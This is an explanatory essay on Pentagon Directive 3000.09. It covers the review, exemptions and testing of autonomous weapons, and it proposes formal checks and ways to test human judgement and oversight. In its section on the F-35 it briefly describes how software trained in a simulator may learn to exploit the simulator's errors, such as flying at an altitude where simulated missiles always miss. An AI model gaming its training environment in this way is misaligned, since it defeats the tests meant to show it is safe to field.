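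The same uncrewed escort could therefore belong to either class, depending on its orders. If a pilot orders it to attack the four fighters approaching from the north, the escort is semi-autonomous, even if its software decides when to fire and which fighter to attack first. If the pilot orders it to attack any fighter of a certain type that enters the area, the escort is autonomous.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both decisions. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Before development, the officials check that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, they check that the system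 has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions.

Directive 3000.09 exempts four kinds of system from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or saturation attacks, and select only materiel targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again against materiel targets;
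- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter in a large-force mission. Suppose an operator supervises an uncrewed escort that protects uncrewed strikers. Officials might treat the escort as exempt if they count an enemy fighter as materiel despite the pilot inside. The directive relies on a separate dictionary to define "materiel" and does not discuss crewed aircraft. The case for an exemption is fairly strong if the escort only intercepts missiles aimed at the strikers, but weak if it flies ahead to clear the area of fighters. Officials must document why a system is exempt, but the directive does not require them to publish the reasons.

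Exempt systems must still be tested. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. Skipping the review could still have a large practical effect, because the three officials would no longer have to confirm that the testing was good enough.

Outsiders know little about how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and says a department official declined to discuss individual systems in January 2023. Congress has since required annual reports to its committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without published decisions, developers and critics cannot check how much evidence reviewers have accepted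 as sufficient in the past.

Testing, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, and the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. A team can therefore collect years of evidence with simulated weapons before the fielding review. This is sensible because the review needs evidence, but the team may have decided what to record long before the reviewers see the results.

### What the tests must cover

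The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The JSAF strike would be poor evidence of this because its enemy mostly patrols. Testing the finished software against a new opponent trained to defeat it would come much closer to meeting the requirement.

Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". A list of formulas isn't enough for this, because people can only write formulas for behaviour they anticipate. Testers would need to find odd missions, for example by searching for runs unlike any earlier ones, and have experienced pilots watch them.

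The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not mean never engaging a target, so a strike force that stayed on the ground to avoid mistakes would fail. The definition gives no number for acceptable levels. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department recognised that someone would have to set them.

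The threshold largely determines how many test runs are needed. Supporting a claim that the rate of unintended engagements is below 0.01% takes about 100 times as many clean runs as supporting a claim that it is below 1%.

After a weapon's initial operational test, engineers must check that any later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify any new operating states. It is easy to see how this would work for Toubman's simulated opponents, whose designers could list every state and transition, but a retrained neural network may have no such list. The Department of Defense defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status, so testers of a network would have to choose which parts of its status matter.

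A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. A small change can greatly affect performance. In BVR Sim, a policy that usually won in the F-22 never won in that aircraft after a change of control settings alone. Running the old and new versions through the same missions would therefore be a better guide than counting changed lines of code, although the reviewers would still have to decide how large a difference is substantial.

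### Turning the phrases into propositions

The table takes the main phrases of the 2023 text and suggests what a program could check in a simulated run.

| Phrase in the directive | Possible check | What remains for people to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "within a timeframe and geographic area" | Every weapon stays inside the approved limits from release to impact | Whether the limits suit the mission |
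| "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" | No release after the limits expire unless an operator has renewed them | Whether the operator had a sound reason to renew |
| "unintended engagement" | No weapon hits anything that the commander had not approved as a target | How much damage nearby is acceptable |
| "risks to non-targets" | Number and distance of neutral aircraft near each shot | How much risk the target justifies |
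| "adaptive adversaries" | None in a single run; the opponents in the whole test set have to vary and adapt | Whether they resemble the real enemy |
| "consistent with commander and operator intentions" | The aircraft follows its recorded orders | What the orders left unsaid |
| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The operator had certain information and a certain amount of time | Whether that was enough |

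Time and area are the easiest to encode. Let W mean that a friendly weapon is in flight or detonating, A that it is inside the approved area, and T that the approved time has not run out. The formula is

G (W → (A and T))

The choice of W can decide whether a run passes. Suppose the approved time ends at minute 30 and a missile needs 40 seconds to reach its target. If the aircraft fires 20 seconds before the deadline, the missile will hit 20 seconds after it. The run would still pass if W covered only the moment of release. The requirement is to "complete" engagements within the limits, so a W that extends to impact fits better. The aircraft then has to predict the missile's flight time before it fires, since it may not be able to call the missile back.

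The rule about stopping can be written as G (L → ¬R), where L means that the limits have expired and no operator has renewed them, and R means that the aircraft releases a weapon. Checking the rule requires a record of the operator's orders and their times, which the JSAF data did not include.

"Unintended engagement" is harder, but simulation helps because the simulator records the true identity of every aircraft. Before a run, the commander could mark the aircraft the force may attack, and a program would then report any hit on an unmarked aircraft. This improves on the proposition about shooting down an aircraft that is not hostile, because some hostile aircraft may also be off limits, for instance after they cross a border. Intentions change during a real mission, so the marks would have to change with the orders.

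A commander's intent includes more than what is in the orders. An escort told to attack fighters in an area might chase one to the far edge while another group attacks the strikers. The escort would have stayed in its area and hit an approved target, but few commanders would have intended that. An analyst could add a rule about staying near the strikers, but someone would then find a case where leaving them was right.

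For such cases, commanders could watch selected missions and say whether the aircraft did what they had intended. The team could then measure "consistent with intentions" by how often the commanders say yes. It would need answers from several commanders, because the aircraft will serve under many. It would also have to record each commander's intentions before the run, because people who know the result may remember their orders differently.

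### Human judgement in a simulation without people

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is hard to encode for another reason. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the phrase requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually or even to be "in the loop" for each engagement. A commander who assesses the area and then sends an aircraft to fight by itself may therefore satisfy the policy.

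A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But according to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Testers need to know which arrangement they are judging. If a human approves each shot, they should test the quality of those approvals. If a human only monitors the system, they should test whether that person notices a mistake in time to stop it.

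A constructive simulation can do neither, because its operators are software too. The analyst could program a simulated operator to stop 90% of bad shots, but the result would only reflect that assumption. This part of the test needs human operators using real displays.

If an aircraft warns its operator four seconds before each shot and nobody objects in 200 shots, every shot may have been justified, or four seconds may have been too short to react. Planting errors would help testers find out which. If they make the software mistake an airliner for a fighter in 40 runs and the operators stop the shot in only ten, the display does not give them effective judgement over that kind of error. If the operators stop it in 38, reviewers still have to decide whether failing to stop the other two is acceptable.

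Much of the judgement may also take place outside the aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Suppose such a program picks a flight of enemy aircraft, an operator accepts the suggestion within a second, and the escort attacks. The escort is formally semi-autonomous because it only followed the operator's choice. If the program often picked the wrong flight, a test of the escort alone would not reveal it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions.

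### Official test methods and who applies them

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, together with its manual on accrediting simulations. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to produce a further set of standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. The Secretary is to work through the head of the National Security Agency. Presidential advisers will review the methods before any publication, and the methods may be classified. The order mentions high-security AI systems in particular, so the methods may have more to do with protecting AI from tampering than with judging air tactics.

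ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a department-wide instruction that connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver software. This would suit an aircraft whose code changes every week, because each version could fly the same simulated missions overnight. However, developers who see the results every morning will gradually fit the software to those missions, so evaluators should keep some missions hidden from them.

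A review by the Government Accountability Office suggests that practice lags behind the written principles. The office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said its requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects. The tenets also come from a memo and are not binding. But Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon is fielded, so a team that reaches that point without a monitoring plan would not meet the requirement.

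The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to provide independent scrutiny. Under the 2023 directive, it oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the systems under its oversight have met the standards. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Its duties under the directive stayed the same. Checking thousands of simulated missions takes people who can question the scenarios and the model, and a smaller office will probably rely more on analysis from the programmes it is judging.

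New organisations will also take part in testing. In September 2026, Hegseth started Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems would handle development testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it its own operational test authority. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

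If one organisation handled both testing and deployment, it could fix faults sooner after finding them. It would also have a conflict of interest, since the same leaders would be responsible for deploying autonomous weapons quickly and for reporting when one is not ready. The armed services already run operational tests of weapons they want to buy, but they use separate test agencies, with DOT&E as an outside check. That check would matter more for the new command, but DOT&E has lost staff.

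### The F-35's 64 simulated missions

Simulated missions have already counted towards the official evaluation of a combat aircraft, the F-35. Pilots flew 64 scored trials for its initial operational test in the Joint Simulation Environment at Naval Air Station Patuxent River, Maryland, finishing in September 2023. Testers used the simulator because real test ranges could not reproduce modern enemy air defences and fighters in the expected numbers. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

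Verifying, validating and accrediting the simulator delayed the trials by years. This delay is the strongest part of the precedent, because the department waited for evidence that the simulator was suitable before it used the scores. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each measure carried or how close the aircraft came to failing any of them.

Because human pilots flew the missions, the trials provide limited evidence about autonomy. The pilots had developed their judgement outside the simulation, and the trials mainly tested how well the aircraft served them. With an autonomous aircraft, the software's judgement is also under test, and software trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated missiles always missed at a certain altitude, a learning agent would fly there, whereas an F-35 pilot who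 noticed the error might report it.

The simulator's accreditation for the F-35's test would not automatically extend to an uncrewed aircraft, which would also need more trials. If 64 independent missions contained no attack on the wrong target, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as 4.6%. That rate may be tolerable when the trials measure what a new jet adds to pilots whose training and record the air force already knows, but it is far too high for software that decides whether to fire.

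### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, are the obvious candidates for the kind of judgement that the JSAF team tried to automate. General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype flew in October. The Air Force chose Collins Aerospace to supply the mission software for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A.

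Both programs use a common government interface so that the Air Force can later move mission software easily from one aircraft to another. The BVR Sim results suggest that the test team would still have to repeat the missions with each new combination of software and aircraft.

Developers can try tactics in simulation first and then fly autonomy software on the VENOM project's modified F-16s, in which a pilot can take over. The first prototype flights were more basic tests, meant to show that the new jets could fly safely. A successful flight of this kind is little evidence that the software would protect a strike aircraft or leave an airliner alone.

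The Air Force does not appear to have published acceptance criteria for the mission software of either aircraft, such as a limit on losses, a maximum rate of wrong targets or a required number of simulated missions. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor NSPM-11 supplies them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a published list of what the software can and cannot handle. But the Air Force could, without revealing tactics, publish the kinds of failure it tests for, the number of runs and the organisation that judges them. Training rules would be a good starting point, since the X-62A team already used them.

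It is also unclear whether a CCA would go through the senior review. The Pentagon official's statement to Bloomberg implies that none of the department's AI ever selects targets by itself. If that is true of a CCA's software, the aircraft is semi-autonomous and exempt. A later software update that let it choose its own targets would bring it under the review.
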